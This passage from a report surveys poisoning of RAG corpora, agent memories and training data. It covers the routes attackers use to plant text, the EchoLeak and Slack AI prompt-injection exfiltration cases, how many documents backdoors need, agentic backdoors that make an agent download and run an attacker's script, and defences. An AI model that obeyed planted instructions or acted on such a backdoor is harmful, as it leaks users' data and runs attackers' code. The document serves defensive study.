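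Separate categories are therefore more useful for choosing defences, as long as the operator remembers that an attack can fit more than one. The answers to the four questions can also guide the response to an incident. If the text contained an instruction, the operator should check what the model could do after reading it. If it contained a false claim, the operator should look for other documents from the same source. If the attack used a trigger, ordinary test questions may not show whether a repair worked. If somebody changed the weights, the operator needs to replace the model as well as remove any planted text. If the system read the text once and kept no copy, there may be nothing to delete, and the investigation will depend on the logs.

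The choice of categories can also affect incident statistics. According to *Infosecurity Magazine*, prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten if recorded incidents alone had determined the ranking. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Classification could also lower the count. If a planted document causes a false answer, one analyst might record the incident as prompt injection, following NIST, and another as a vector and embedding weakness. A third, who saw only the answer, might record it as misinformation, which OWASP considers one of the top risks by number of incidents.

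## Who can write to a retrieval corpus

A planted text has no effect until it is in the corpus, and in most experiments so far the researchers put it there themselves. In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) listed published attacks by the stage of a model's lifecycle and found that most, including those on RAG, assume an attacker who can add or change data. They consider this assumption poorly justified. They argue that in practice a RAG database is an internal resource, especially in healthcare, education and finance, and that companies can keep attackers out with encryption and role-based access control, which gives employees permissions according to their jobs. They accept that some papers describe how an attacker could gain access, but they consider those scenarios rare and ask for more evidence.

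Both controls limit who can open or edit a company's files, but the company's own software can still store text that an outsider sends in. If the shop's assistant searches the shop's inbox, a customer can add a passage to the corpus by sending an email. Write access therefore means any way to put text into a retrieval corpus, including getting an employee or an agent to store it.

| Route | Who has it | What stands in the way | How long the text stays |
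|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages and wikis | Anyone | Search ranking, spam filters, moderators | Until somebody removes it and the index updates |
| Incoming email | Anyone with an employee's address | Spam filters, filters for injected instructions | Until the recipient or a retention rule deletes it |
| Shared drives, chats and tickets | Employees, guests and, for tickets, customers | Folder and channel permissions | Often years |
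| User feedback | Any user | Moderation, limits on each account | As long as the system reuses it |
| Memories an agent saves | The user, and anyone whose text the agent reads | The agent's own choice of what to save | Until the user or the agent deletes it |
| Third-party data feeds | The supplier, and whoever controls its sources | The supplier's checks | Until a corrected delivery replaces it |
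| Insiders | Employees and contractors | Permissions, logs, the risk of dismissal | As long as any other document |
| The vector database itself | Administrators and intruders | Passwords, network security | Until the operator deletes it or rebuilds the index |

An attacker also has to know which sources the system reads. According to MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets*, an attacker can find out by reading public documentation about the system, or by asking it questions and looking for references to its sources in its answers. The citations that help users check an answer can therefore also show an attacker where to plant text.

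The evidence for these routes comes from measurements, in which researchers count or estimate something without attacking anyone; demonstrations, in which they carry out the attack themselves; and real attacks, which somebody has tried on the public.

### How much of Wikipedia an attacker could poison

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), the source of the best-known measurement, estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. The 6.5% is the share of articles in which a malicious edit would survive long enough to enter an official snapshot. Wikipedia publishes these complete copies twice a month, and AI developers train models on them.

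The researchers made no edits, because they thought it unethical. They used public records instead:

1. They worked out when Wikipedia's software had copied each article for one snapshot and used this to predict when it would copy the article for the next. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.
2. They examined 18 months of edits, picked out those whose comments showed that an editor was undoing something, and measured the time since the previous edit. About 32% of these reversions took more than an hour.
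3. They calculated how often an edit would be early enough to enter the snapshot but late enough to escape reversion first.

The estimate uses cautious assumptions about timing but ignores bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, which the researchers expected to keep a real attacker below 6.5%. They repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and got figures from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Most of these Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because their snapshot times were more predictable.

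A snapshot permanently keeps any malicious edit it captures, even if a volunteer removes the edit from the live page a minute later, but a live index drops a reverted edit at its next update. If a search engine copies a page once a day at an unpredictable moment, an edit that lasts five minutes has only a 1 in 288 chance of being copied, and about half of the reversions in the study came within that time. An edit that lasts 2.5 hours, the study's average, has a chance of about 1 in 10. A system that updates its index after every change would pick up every malicious edit, but would also drop each one as soon as a volunteer undid it.

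The 6.5% figure therefore has little relevance to an assistant that searches the live web. It is more relevant to a RAG system whose corpus is a Wikipedia snapshot, as in many corpus-poisoning experiments. A malicious edit stays in such a corpus for up to 19 days if the operator installs every new snapshot, and permanently if the operator never updates it. The method also counts only edits that somebody undid, so it can't measure how long a subtle falsehood lasts when nobody notices it.

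### What people already plant on the web

An attacker who owns a website can publish on it without interference from volunteer editors, so the main obstacle is getting the page retrieved. In April 2026, Google reported how often site owners plant instructions for AI systems. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They used Gemini to classify the matches and then checked the results by hand.

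Many of the instructions were harmless, such as pranks and requests to add context to a summary. Others told assistants to promote a business, and a few were attempts to steal data or delete files. These attempts were mostly crude, and Google considered the destructive ones unlikely to work. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute figures, so the starting number may have been very small.

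These were real attempts, and other security researchers have found similar ones. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reports such instructions on live web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint ran its own scan and, like Google, found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several sites, which suggests that people are sharing tools.

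Google's search would have missed a page that, like passage E, makes a false claim without giving an instruction. It also left out most social media, where some of the clearest examples come from. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes groups that post false stories for AI systems to pick up. One Reddit community devoted to this started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies, a real attack that changed an answer and required only the access any member of the public has.

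Researchers have demonstrated the same weakness. *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* (Antipov, 2026) reports on work from Cornell University in which short comments by ordinary users misled AI search. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) describes research in which changes to public web content influenced answers. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing pages so that AI systems will use them, and much of it is ordinary marketing.

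He and colleagues' objection is about private databases. It does not apply to systems that search the open web, where the evidence is different, and they don't really claim that it does. They name web crawling as a realistic target for future research.

### An email from outside the company

The strongest counterexample inside a company is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security found in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who had no account at the victim's company and could not ask Copilot anything, but could email an employee. Copilot could read the employee's mail and files. When the employee later asked it a question, ordinary retrieval could bring the attacker's email into the prompt, where hidden instructions made Copilot leak confidential data without the employee clicking on anything.

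The company's spam filter had no obvious reason to stop the email, which contained only text and no malware. Microsoft also had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but Aim Security's wording got past it.

Aim Security demonstrated EchoLeak on a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and published its findings in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its servers in May. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

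The fix closed a way of getting data out, but outside email can still enter the corpus of any assistant designed to search an inbox. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts, but employees who use them lose Copilot's help with much of their correspondence. Google faces a similar problem with Gemini in its Workspace office software. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes attacks through the data sources Gemini reads and does not expect any single fix to end them.

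### Colleagues, chats and shared files

In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated the insider route on Slack AI, which answers questions from a company's Slack messages. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, describes Slack AI as a RAG-style search over the public and private messages a user can see. In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the attacker belonged to the same workspace as the victim. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted a message there. The victim kept an API key, a secret code that gives software access to a service, in a private channel the attacker couldn't open.

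When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both messages. It followed the attacker's instruction and produced a link that would send the key to the attacker if the victim clicked it. The answer cited only the victim's own channel, so the victim had no easy way to tell where the link came from.

Slack at first replied that the evidence was insufficient, because all members of a workspace are meant to be able to search its public channels. Slack's permissions did work as designed, since the attacker never gained the right to read the private channel. But any member could post text that a colleague's assistant would search, and access control of the kind He and colleagues describe doesn't prevent this. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published its account.

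An outsider might be able to add text to a corpus through an employee. PromptArmor argued that an attacker could hide instructions in a PDF and wait for an employee to download it and upload it to Slack. Slack AI began to include uploaded files in its answers on the day PromptArmor reported the flaw. PromptArmor had already finished testing, so this attack is plausible but has not been demonstrated. Support tickets are another plausible but undemonstrated route. If a shop's AI assistant searches old tickets for answers, every customer can write to its corpus, but the case for this route rests mostly on its similarity to email.

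### Four ways into an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes for later sessions. When an agent searches these notes, they are a retrieval corpus, and the agent writes much of it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) orders published attacks on memory by how much access they need. In AgentPoison, the attacker writes directly to the agent's memory. In MINJA, the attacker only asks the agent questions, which lead it to write the malicious record itself. In eTAMP, the attacker never interacts with the agent and only changes a web page that the agent reads.

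*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) raises an objection similar to that of He and colleagues. It argues that most memory attacks are impractical because the attacker needs direct access to the memory store or to the agent, and access to the agent would require the user's login. This objection is reasonable for one person's private assistant but weaker for an agent that serves many customers from a shared memory, because an attacker can use their own account. The paper favors an attack in which the agent reads untrusted text through its tools and saves it during normal work.

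Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, studied this route most thoroughly. Their attacker can't see or edit the memory, can't pose as the user and doesn't know which model the agent runs on. The attacker can only place text in pages, documents, emails or other material that the agent will read. Dash and colleagues identified four channels through which such text can enter memory:

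- **Explicit instruction.** The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it as given.
- **Standing policy.** The operator's prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the agent decides that the text qualifies.
- **Compaction.** The agent summarises a session when it ends or grows too long, and the summary includes the attacker's claim.
- **Experience to procedure.** The agent turns a completed task into a reusable set of steps, including one that the attacker introduced.

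They also identified nine structural weaknesses that leave these channels open. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of which source a statement came from. Two are in the prompts: rules about what to save are vague, and instructions for summarising don't distinguish trusted sources from untrusted ones. The other five are in the design of the system:

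- Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the saving.
- Text from every source shares one context.
- An attacker can influence when compaction happens through the length of the planted text.
- Nothing inspects a new procedure before the agent stores it.
- An agent that refines its own procedures treats each run without an error as proof that they work, so a harmful step becomes more firmly established.

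Dash and colleagues then tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with their default settings. After each task, another model checked whether the agent had saved the attacker's message. If it had, the researchers started a new session with a related request and checked whether the message affected the agent's behavior. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of cases in which the agent saved the message. The second, the product of the paper's two success rates, is the share of all cases in which the message also affected the later session.

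| Planted text | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| An order to remember something | 18.3% / 8.1% | 42.7% / 36.8% |
| An order that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% / 9.4% | 76.0% / 70.5% |
| A claim repeated until it enters the summary | 45.1% / 5.1% | 85.2% / 59.5% |
| A plausible false fact | 8.3% / 0.5% | 64.5% / 27.2% |
| A fake record of a successful task | 31.7% / 3.7% | 73.3% / 26.0% |
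| A task with an added harmful step | Not applicable | 58.3% / 36.0% |

Averaged across attack types, about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw affected a later session, compared with 43% on HERMES. HERMES saves to memory more freely and loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, so a planted entry doesn't have to be retrieved by a search. OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it, and most planted entries never influenced it. The retrieval condition therefore protects an agent's memory much as it protects any other corpus, as long as the agent has to search.

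The plain false fact was the least successful text on OpenClaw but among the hardest to detect. The best of four prompt-injection detectors caught 84% of the more conspicuous attacks, such as orders to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like legitimate content.

These laboratory demonstrations used a single model. In the email, Slack and web tests, the agent received the planted text in a block marked as untrusted and did not have to fetch it, so the rates may differ in a real deployment. Other agents may save information more selectively. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that earlier attacks fail against memories that store only selected information, and presents an attack designed to get past this selection.

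### Companies that plant memories

Ordinary businesses have tried to manipulate assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend its products. Most were in the links of "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary and adds an instruction to remember the company. The companies worked in fields such as health, finance and legal services, and free tools make the buttons easy to add to a website.

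The count covers attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many succeeded. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported in Copilot. Dash and colleagues' success rates can't be used to estimate how many succeeded, because their attacker cannot send a message as the user, whereas the buttons deliver the instruction as if the user had typed it.

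Users can usually view their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but few will look without a reason. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page becomes a saved "fact" that an agent retrieves weeks later for an unrelated task. By then, the user is unlikely to connect the bad advice with the page.

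### Feedback, data feeds and the database itself

Some systems store users' corrections or highly rated answers and retrieve them as examples, which lets every user write to the corpus. MINJA is the closest demonstration because its attacker changes the agent's memory through ordinary use, but it targeted agents, not feedback forms.

The security of a data feed depends on the supplier's sources as well as the supplier. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains that have since expired, so an attacker can buy one and change what later users receive. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* found that for less than $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset studied. The researchers looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none.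 A RAG operator who buys a list of approved websites and keeps fetching pages from it could have the same problem, but the paper measured it in training data.

Direct access to the vector database would let an attacker skip every check on incoming documents. MITRE lists vector databases among the systems an intruder may move to after breaking into a network, but it doesn't describe a particular incident. The objection from He and colleagues is strongest for this route, because passwords and permissions are meant to prevent such access. An attacker with that much control may have easier ways to do harm, such as stealing the documents. An entry added straight to the database has no source document, so reviewing the documents would not reveal it, but rebuilding the index from them would remove it.

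### Text that outlasts its source

When a document enters the corpus through the normal process, deleting the original from a shared drive may not remove it from the corpus. *資料投毒與知識庫污染* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese tutorial on AI security, demonstrated this with an invented refund policy altered to allow 180 days. After the operator withdrew the false version, all five test queries still retrieved it until the corpus was rebuilt. The test had only 20 runs on one system, and software that immediately passes deletions on to the corpus would behave differently.

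Agents' memories are harder to clean for much the same reason as extracted graphs are. Lin and colleagues note that one saved item can leave traces in conversation logs, summaries, indexes, lessons the agent has drawn and copies shared with other agents.

### Which routes have good evidence

The evidence is strongest for public web pages. Google measured real attempts to plant instructions, and in the DuckDuckGo case a false claim reached an answer. Email has the next-best evidence, because EchoLeak showed that an outsider could get text into the private material that a leading product searches. The Slack demonstration is about equally strong evidence for the insider route, though the attacker needed an account in the workspace. For saved memories, Microsoft counted real attempts by companies to plant them, but the success rates come only from laboratory tests.

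The evidence for uploaded files, tickets, feedback and data feeds is mostly indirect, and the evidence for the database itself is even thinner. He and colleagues are therefore right about a closed archive that takes in only documents its staff have written or checked, but their argument does not extend to company databases in general, because an assistant that searches email or reads web pages routinely takes in outsiders' text. They are still right to ask for more evidence on one point, since none of these cases is a real attack in which an outsider planted a false document in a company's private corpus and changed the answers its employees received.

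## How much poison an attack needs at each stage

Some routes into a corpus let an attacker add more text than others. A customer can easily send a shop five emails, but 5,000 would attract attention. An attack's poison budget is the amount of malicious material it needs. Researchers count it differently for retrieval and for training, so the published figures are hard to compare.

### Four ways to count the same attack

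Suppose an attacker adds n items to a collection of |D| genuine ones to change the answers to M questions. There are four common measures of the budget:

- the number of items, n
- the share of the data, n / (|D| + n)
- the number of items per target question, n / M
- the share of the top-k, m / k, where m is the number of planted items among the k that the system retrieves for a question

In the main PoisonedRAG test, the attacker planted five texts per question in a corpus of 2,681,468. This is how the budget looks for one question and for 1,000:

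| Measure | One question | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 5 | 5,000 |
| Share of the corpus | 0.00019%, about two per million | 0.19% |
| Items per target question | 5 | 5 |
| Share of the top five | Up to 100% | Up to 100% |

The same attack method can look tiny at two texts per million or large at 5,000 texts. The share of poisoned texts also depends on the size of the corpus, even when the attack doesn't change. In the Wikipedia corpus of 21 million passages, five texts were only 0.24 per million, and the attack success rate (ASR) on the Natural Questions targets was 95%, compared with 97% in the smaller corpus.

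In the shop example, passage E was 20% of the corpus. If the corpus had a million more passages about cafés, E would be about one passage in a million, but it would still take up half of the prompt.

### Competing for one question

A planted passage competes only with the passages closest to the question, and there may be just a few of these in a corpus of millions. Once it reaches the top-k, what matters is how many genuine passages are there with it. Zou and colleagues tested this by varying the number of planted texts among the five that the generator received. These are the ASRs for the black-box attack:

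| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first planted text had by far the largest effect, and adding more mostly made the attack more reliable. The attack can work even when planted texts are a small share of the prompt. When the system retrieved 50 texts, the five planted ones made up about 10%, and the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA targets.

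A planted passage usually affects very few questions. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attack had not targeted, the system retrieved a planted text for only 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An attacker who wants to change another answer therefore usually has to plant more text. The exceptions are attacks with a reusable trigger, such as Phantom, which uses a single passage to target any question that mentions a chosen name. The number of planted texts per question is not a very useful measure for these attacks.

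### 250 documents in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for using computing power efficiently. The other half came only from the two smallest sizes and trained on about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document contained the start of a genuine text, then a trigger,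 then random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size. It worked with 250 and failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

This kind of backdoor has to change the model's weights, which takes repeated exposure. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of texts used for a single weight update. The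 researchers suspect that success depends on the number of successive updates that include poisoned examples.

Clean data does little to dilute the poison, perhaps because it rarely contains the trigger, just as passages about cafés don't compete to be retrieved for a question about lamps. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn, which may offset any dilution. But continued training on clean data did slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor.

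The figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour in a raw model. Before release, developers post-train a model to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. The pretraining backdoors in this study did not persist through post-training.

### A harmful action that survives post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) set a harder goal, which was to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker when a trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or about 100 million tokens. Judging by the document counts in their smaller tests, this was roughly 500,000 short documents.

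They used two kinds of trigger. The ordinary-string trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear naturally on that company's machines. The rare-string trigger was a sequence of unusual characters that an attacker would have to inject into something the agent reads. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter agent:

| Measure | Ordinary string | Injected rare string |
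|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 32 attempts | 92.7% | 10.5% |
| Success on a single attempt | 50.9% | 1.8% |

The single-attempt rates are the better comparison with PoisonedRAG, whose results come from one answer per question, though counting 32 attempts is reasonable for an agent that will meet the trigger many times. Repeated attempts also helped less with the rare-string trigger than they would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. In that case, a single-attempt rate of 1.8% would give at least one success in 32 attempts for roughly 40% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated on certain prompts.

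The attack's success depended heavily on how the poison was worded. The figures above are for documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. When the poison instead consisted of example conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, success within 32 attempts fell to 3.2% for the ordinary string and to zero for the rare one, at the same 0.1% share. Success also varied with model size. With the ordinary string and the prose documents, the rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one.

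Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the 4-billion-parameter agent with the rare-string trigger:

| Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | Success within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

Each row shows a single training run, and results vary widely by chance. The three runs at 0.1% ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, and the table shows the highest. The difference between the last two rows is probably also noise. The agent never ran the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so even 1.4% is a real effect, though a weak one.

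Hu and colleagues' five runs with 250 documents, across three model sizes and both triggers, all had a success rate of zero. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the behaviour was more complicated and had to survive post-training. The documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680, so the run with 2,500 documents is the closest match in total tokens to Souly and colleagues' 250.

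Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia, the most an attacker could manage in the snapshot study, would corrupt about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. By that estimate, an outsider could poison 0.1% of a training set through Wikipedia, but this would take more than a third of that maximum, and Wikipedia's volunteers would surely notice vandalism on that scale. An attacker could also publish poisoned pages on their own websites, if the pages got past the developer's filters.

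### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test could have missed the backdoor.

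Fine-tuning attacks can work with few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues in which as few as 100 gave chosen words a negative slant in a model called T5. But fine-tuning data often comes from contractors or the developer's own staff, so an attacker may still struggle to insert even a small number of examples. Attacks on retrievers can require poisoning a larger share of the training data. The attack that used grammatical errors as a trigger altered a fifth of the retriever's training pairs.

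The amount of poison an attack needs varies by model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested published attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model. One kind of backdoor failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, although earlier work had found it almost perfectly effective in larger models. They also found that entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training, so this damage can occur without any poison.

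### What 250 documents would buy

A PoisonedRAG attack that plants five texts per question could target 50 questions with 250 documents. At an attack success rate of 97%, it would change about 48 answers. The attacker could instead plant one text for each of 250 questions. If every text reached the top five results and succeeded 48% of the time, about 120 answers would change, although the attacker couldn't count on changing any particular one. Attacks designed to work with a single document could change more answers.

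In pretraining, the same number of documents gave Souly and colleagues a backdoor that responded to a trigger in any prompt. That sounds like much better value, but the two attacks differ in too many ways for the counts to settle it:

- **Effect.** The backdoor produced gibberish, which a user would notice at once. PoisonedRAG produced a specific false answer.
- **Who sets it off.** Somebody has to enter the trigger. PoisonedRAG's victims only have to ask an ordinary question, though it has to be close to one the attacker expected.
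- **Length.** The 250 training documents contained 420,000 tokens. PoisonedRAG's passages have about 30 words plus the question, so 250 of them would come to roughly 10,000 words.
- **Reach.** A backdoor in a language model could affect every product built on it, if it survived post-training. A planted passage affects only the systems that search that corpus.
- **Timing and removal.** A planted passage takes effect sooner than training poison but is easier to remove, since deleting poisoned documents doesn't repair a model that has already trained on them.

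The poisoned share of the data is no better a guide to an attack's effect. In PoisonedRAG, five passages for one question made up 0.00019% of the corpus and changed one answer. The 250 documents made up nearly the same share of the largest model's training data, 0.00016%, but changed the model's response to every prompt with the trigger.

### Depth, duplicate databases and the generator

The number of passages an attacker needs also depends on how the operator sets up the system. Pereira and colleagues tested all 432 combinations of seven settings. They planted one passage per question in each poisoned database and measured how each setting changed the results, but they did not search for the smallest number of passages that worked.

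A planted passage appeared in the results more often when more passages were retrieved, by about 4 percentage points at k = 3 and 9 points at k = 5, compared with k = 2. Zou and colleagues found that the ASR falls as k rises above 5, but in their test five planted texts already filled nearly all the top places, so a larger k mostly added genuine passages. A larger k gives a single planted passage more chances to be retrieved, but it also brings in more passages that might contradict it. Pereira and colleagues found that the ASR rose with k mainly when the retriever was weak.

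They also tested systems that search two databases holding the same genuine documents. Adding a clean second database lowered the ASR by about 4 points, because its passages competed with the planted one. Poisoning the second database as well raised the ASR by about 6 points, which more than cancelled the benefit. A duplicate database therefore helps only if the attacker can't write to it. If the operator automatically copies new documents to both databases, the attacker's passage reaches both without extra work.

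The choice of generator affected the ASR most. The rate was about 17 points higher with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b than with Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which declined to answer more often. Passage size and overlap had little effect, though the researchers tried only two values of each.

### The subject of the corpus

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) examines how the subject of a corpus affects a two-document attack. The first document is mostly legitimate text that links ordinary topics to the attacker's subject, and the second contains the harmful instructions. The attacker wants the retriever to return both for a target question and neither for most harmless questions.

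In a corpus of 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security, both planted documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks. In a sample of Wikipedia, both did so in all 25 attacks, but they also appeared for at least 92% of the harmless questions on average, so none of the attacks stayed hidden. Thornton attributes this to security terms being unusual in Wikipedia, which makes the planted documents stand out whenever a question is close to the subject. On the security site, they compete with thousands of genuine documents that use the same terms.

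This fits the shop example, where a passage about Velmo lamps easily outranked the others because none of them mentioned the brand. But the two main tests also differed in size, since the Wikipedia sample had only 2,000 documents. A smaller pilot, with nine attacks on each corpus, gave similar results. Thornton counts the Wikipedia attacks as complete failures because they did not stay hidden. An attacker who only wanted a harmful answer and didn't mind being noticed would find the Wikipedia corpus easier to attack.

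The search method also changed what the attacker needed. When Thornton combined embeddings with keyword search on the security corpus, the share of attacks that retrieved both documents fell from 38% to zero. When the attacker optimised the documents for both kinds of search, all 25 attacks retrieved both, and 20% to 44% also stayed hidden. Thornton compares that range with the original 38%, but the 38% includes attacks that didn't stay hidden. Only 6% of the original attacks were both retrieved and hidden, so the adapted attack did better against the combined search than the original did against embeddings alone. Thornton tested the adapted attack on only 2,000 documents, which probably made it easier.

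Keyword search therefore mainly hinders attackers who don't account for it. Passages that open with a copy of the question, such as PoisonedRAG's black-box passages, already suit keyword search.

Thornton also tried the attack on 156,777 documents from a network security company. Poisoned documents written for a different corpus never reached the results in three attempts, while those optimised with the company system's own embedding model ranked first or second all three times. Three attempts are few, and the first set had also been built for a different embedding model, so the test can't show how much the subject matter mattered on its own. But both versions used two documents per attack, so the attacker succeeded by learning more about the target, without planting more documents.

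## Defences and how their success is measured

An operator can try to stop a planted passage when it enters the corpus, when the retriever returns it or when the generator reads it. The operator can also trace a false answer back to the planted passage and delete that passage. The number of planted passages affects how well these defences work, because some rely on a false passage differing from the rest and others rely on several false passages resembling one another.

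### Checks before a passage enters the corpus

A provenance check accepts or rejects a passage based on its source, not its content. The shop could accept passages about returns only from the manager's folder, which would keep out passage E if a customer had sent it. In He's tests on building standards, an approved list of documents stopped most of the successful graph attacks. An operator can't draw up such a list for the whole web, and the list doesn't help if an attacker takes over an approved author's account.

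Other checks examine the text, often by measuring its perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the wording) and rejecting anything above a threshold. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, measured perplexity with GPT-2 on documents from Natural Questions. Clean documents scored 143. Documents with gibberish optimised for the retriever ANCE scored 5,726 or more, so a filter would easily catch them. But documents with a copy of the question added scored 119, and documents paraphrased by a language model to suit the retriever scored 74. A filter strict enough to reject these would also reject ordinary documents.

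### Filtering what the retriever returns

RAGPart, one of the two defences in that paper, changes how the system represents each document, so that a few added words have less influence on the ranking:

1. Software cuts each document into N fragments and embeds each one separately.
2. It averages the embeddings of every possible group of c fragments, which gives each document several embeddings.
3. When a question arrives, the system makes a separate top-k list for each grouping and keeps the documents that appear on the most lists.

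This works because retrievers tend to give a fragment an embedding similar to that of the whole document. Suppose a document has five fragments, two of which contain the attacker's added text, and the software averages the embeddings of every possible group of three. Of the ten groups, one contains no poisoned fragment, six contain one, and three contain both. If a single poisoned fragment could spoil a group, nine would be spoiled. If averaging makes a single one harmless, only three are spoiled, and the document loses the vote.

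With p poisoned fragments, and C(N, c) for the number of ways to choose c fragments from N, the condition for safety is

C(N, c) − C(N − p, c) − p · C(N − p, c − 1) < ½ · C(N, c)

The assumption that one poisoned fragment does no harm is essential here. Even if it holds, the condition fails when three of the five fragments are poisoned, because seven of the ten groups then contain at least two poisoned ones. The system must also store ten embeddings for each document instead of one.

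RAGMask, the second defence, hides short stretches of each retrieved document in turn. If hiding a stretch sharply lowers the document's score, RAGMask removes that stretch and ranks the document again. In tests with four retrievers, both defences made it harder to get an irrelevant document retrieved by adding text to it. But Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither can stop a passage that is both false and relevant. Passage E is entirely about returning a lamp, so it contains nothing suspicious for either defence to remove.

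*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes TrustRAG as a two-stage defence. The first stage groups the retrieved passages by their embeddings and removes groups whose members are suspiciously alike, since attacks such as PoisonedRAG plant several similar texts for one question. It also compares the wording, to avoid discarding genuine passages that share a subject. In the second stage, the generator compares the remaining passages with its own knowledge and resolves any conflicts. A single planted passage has no near-copies, so the second stage has to deal with it.

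### Reading passages separately

In RobustRAG, the generator reads each passage separately and software combines the results, so a false passage can't affect how the generator reads the others. The simplest version of this idea counts the answer from each passage as one vote.

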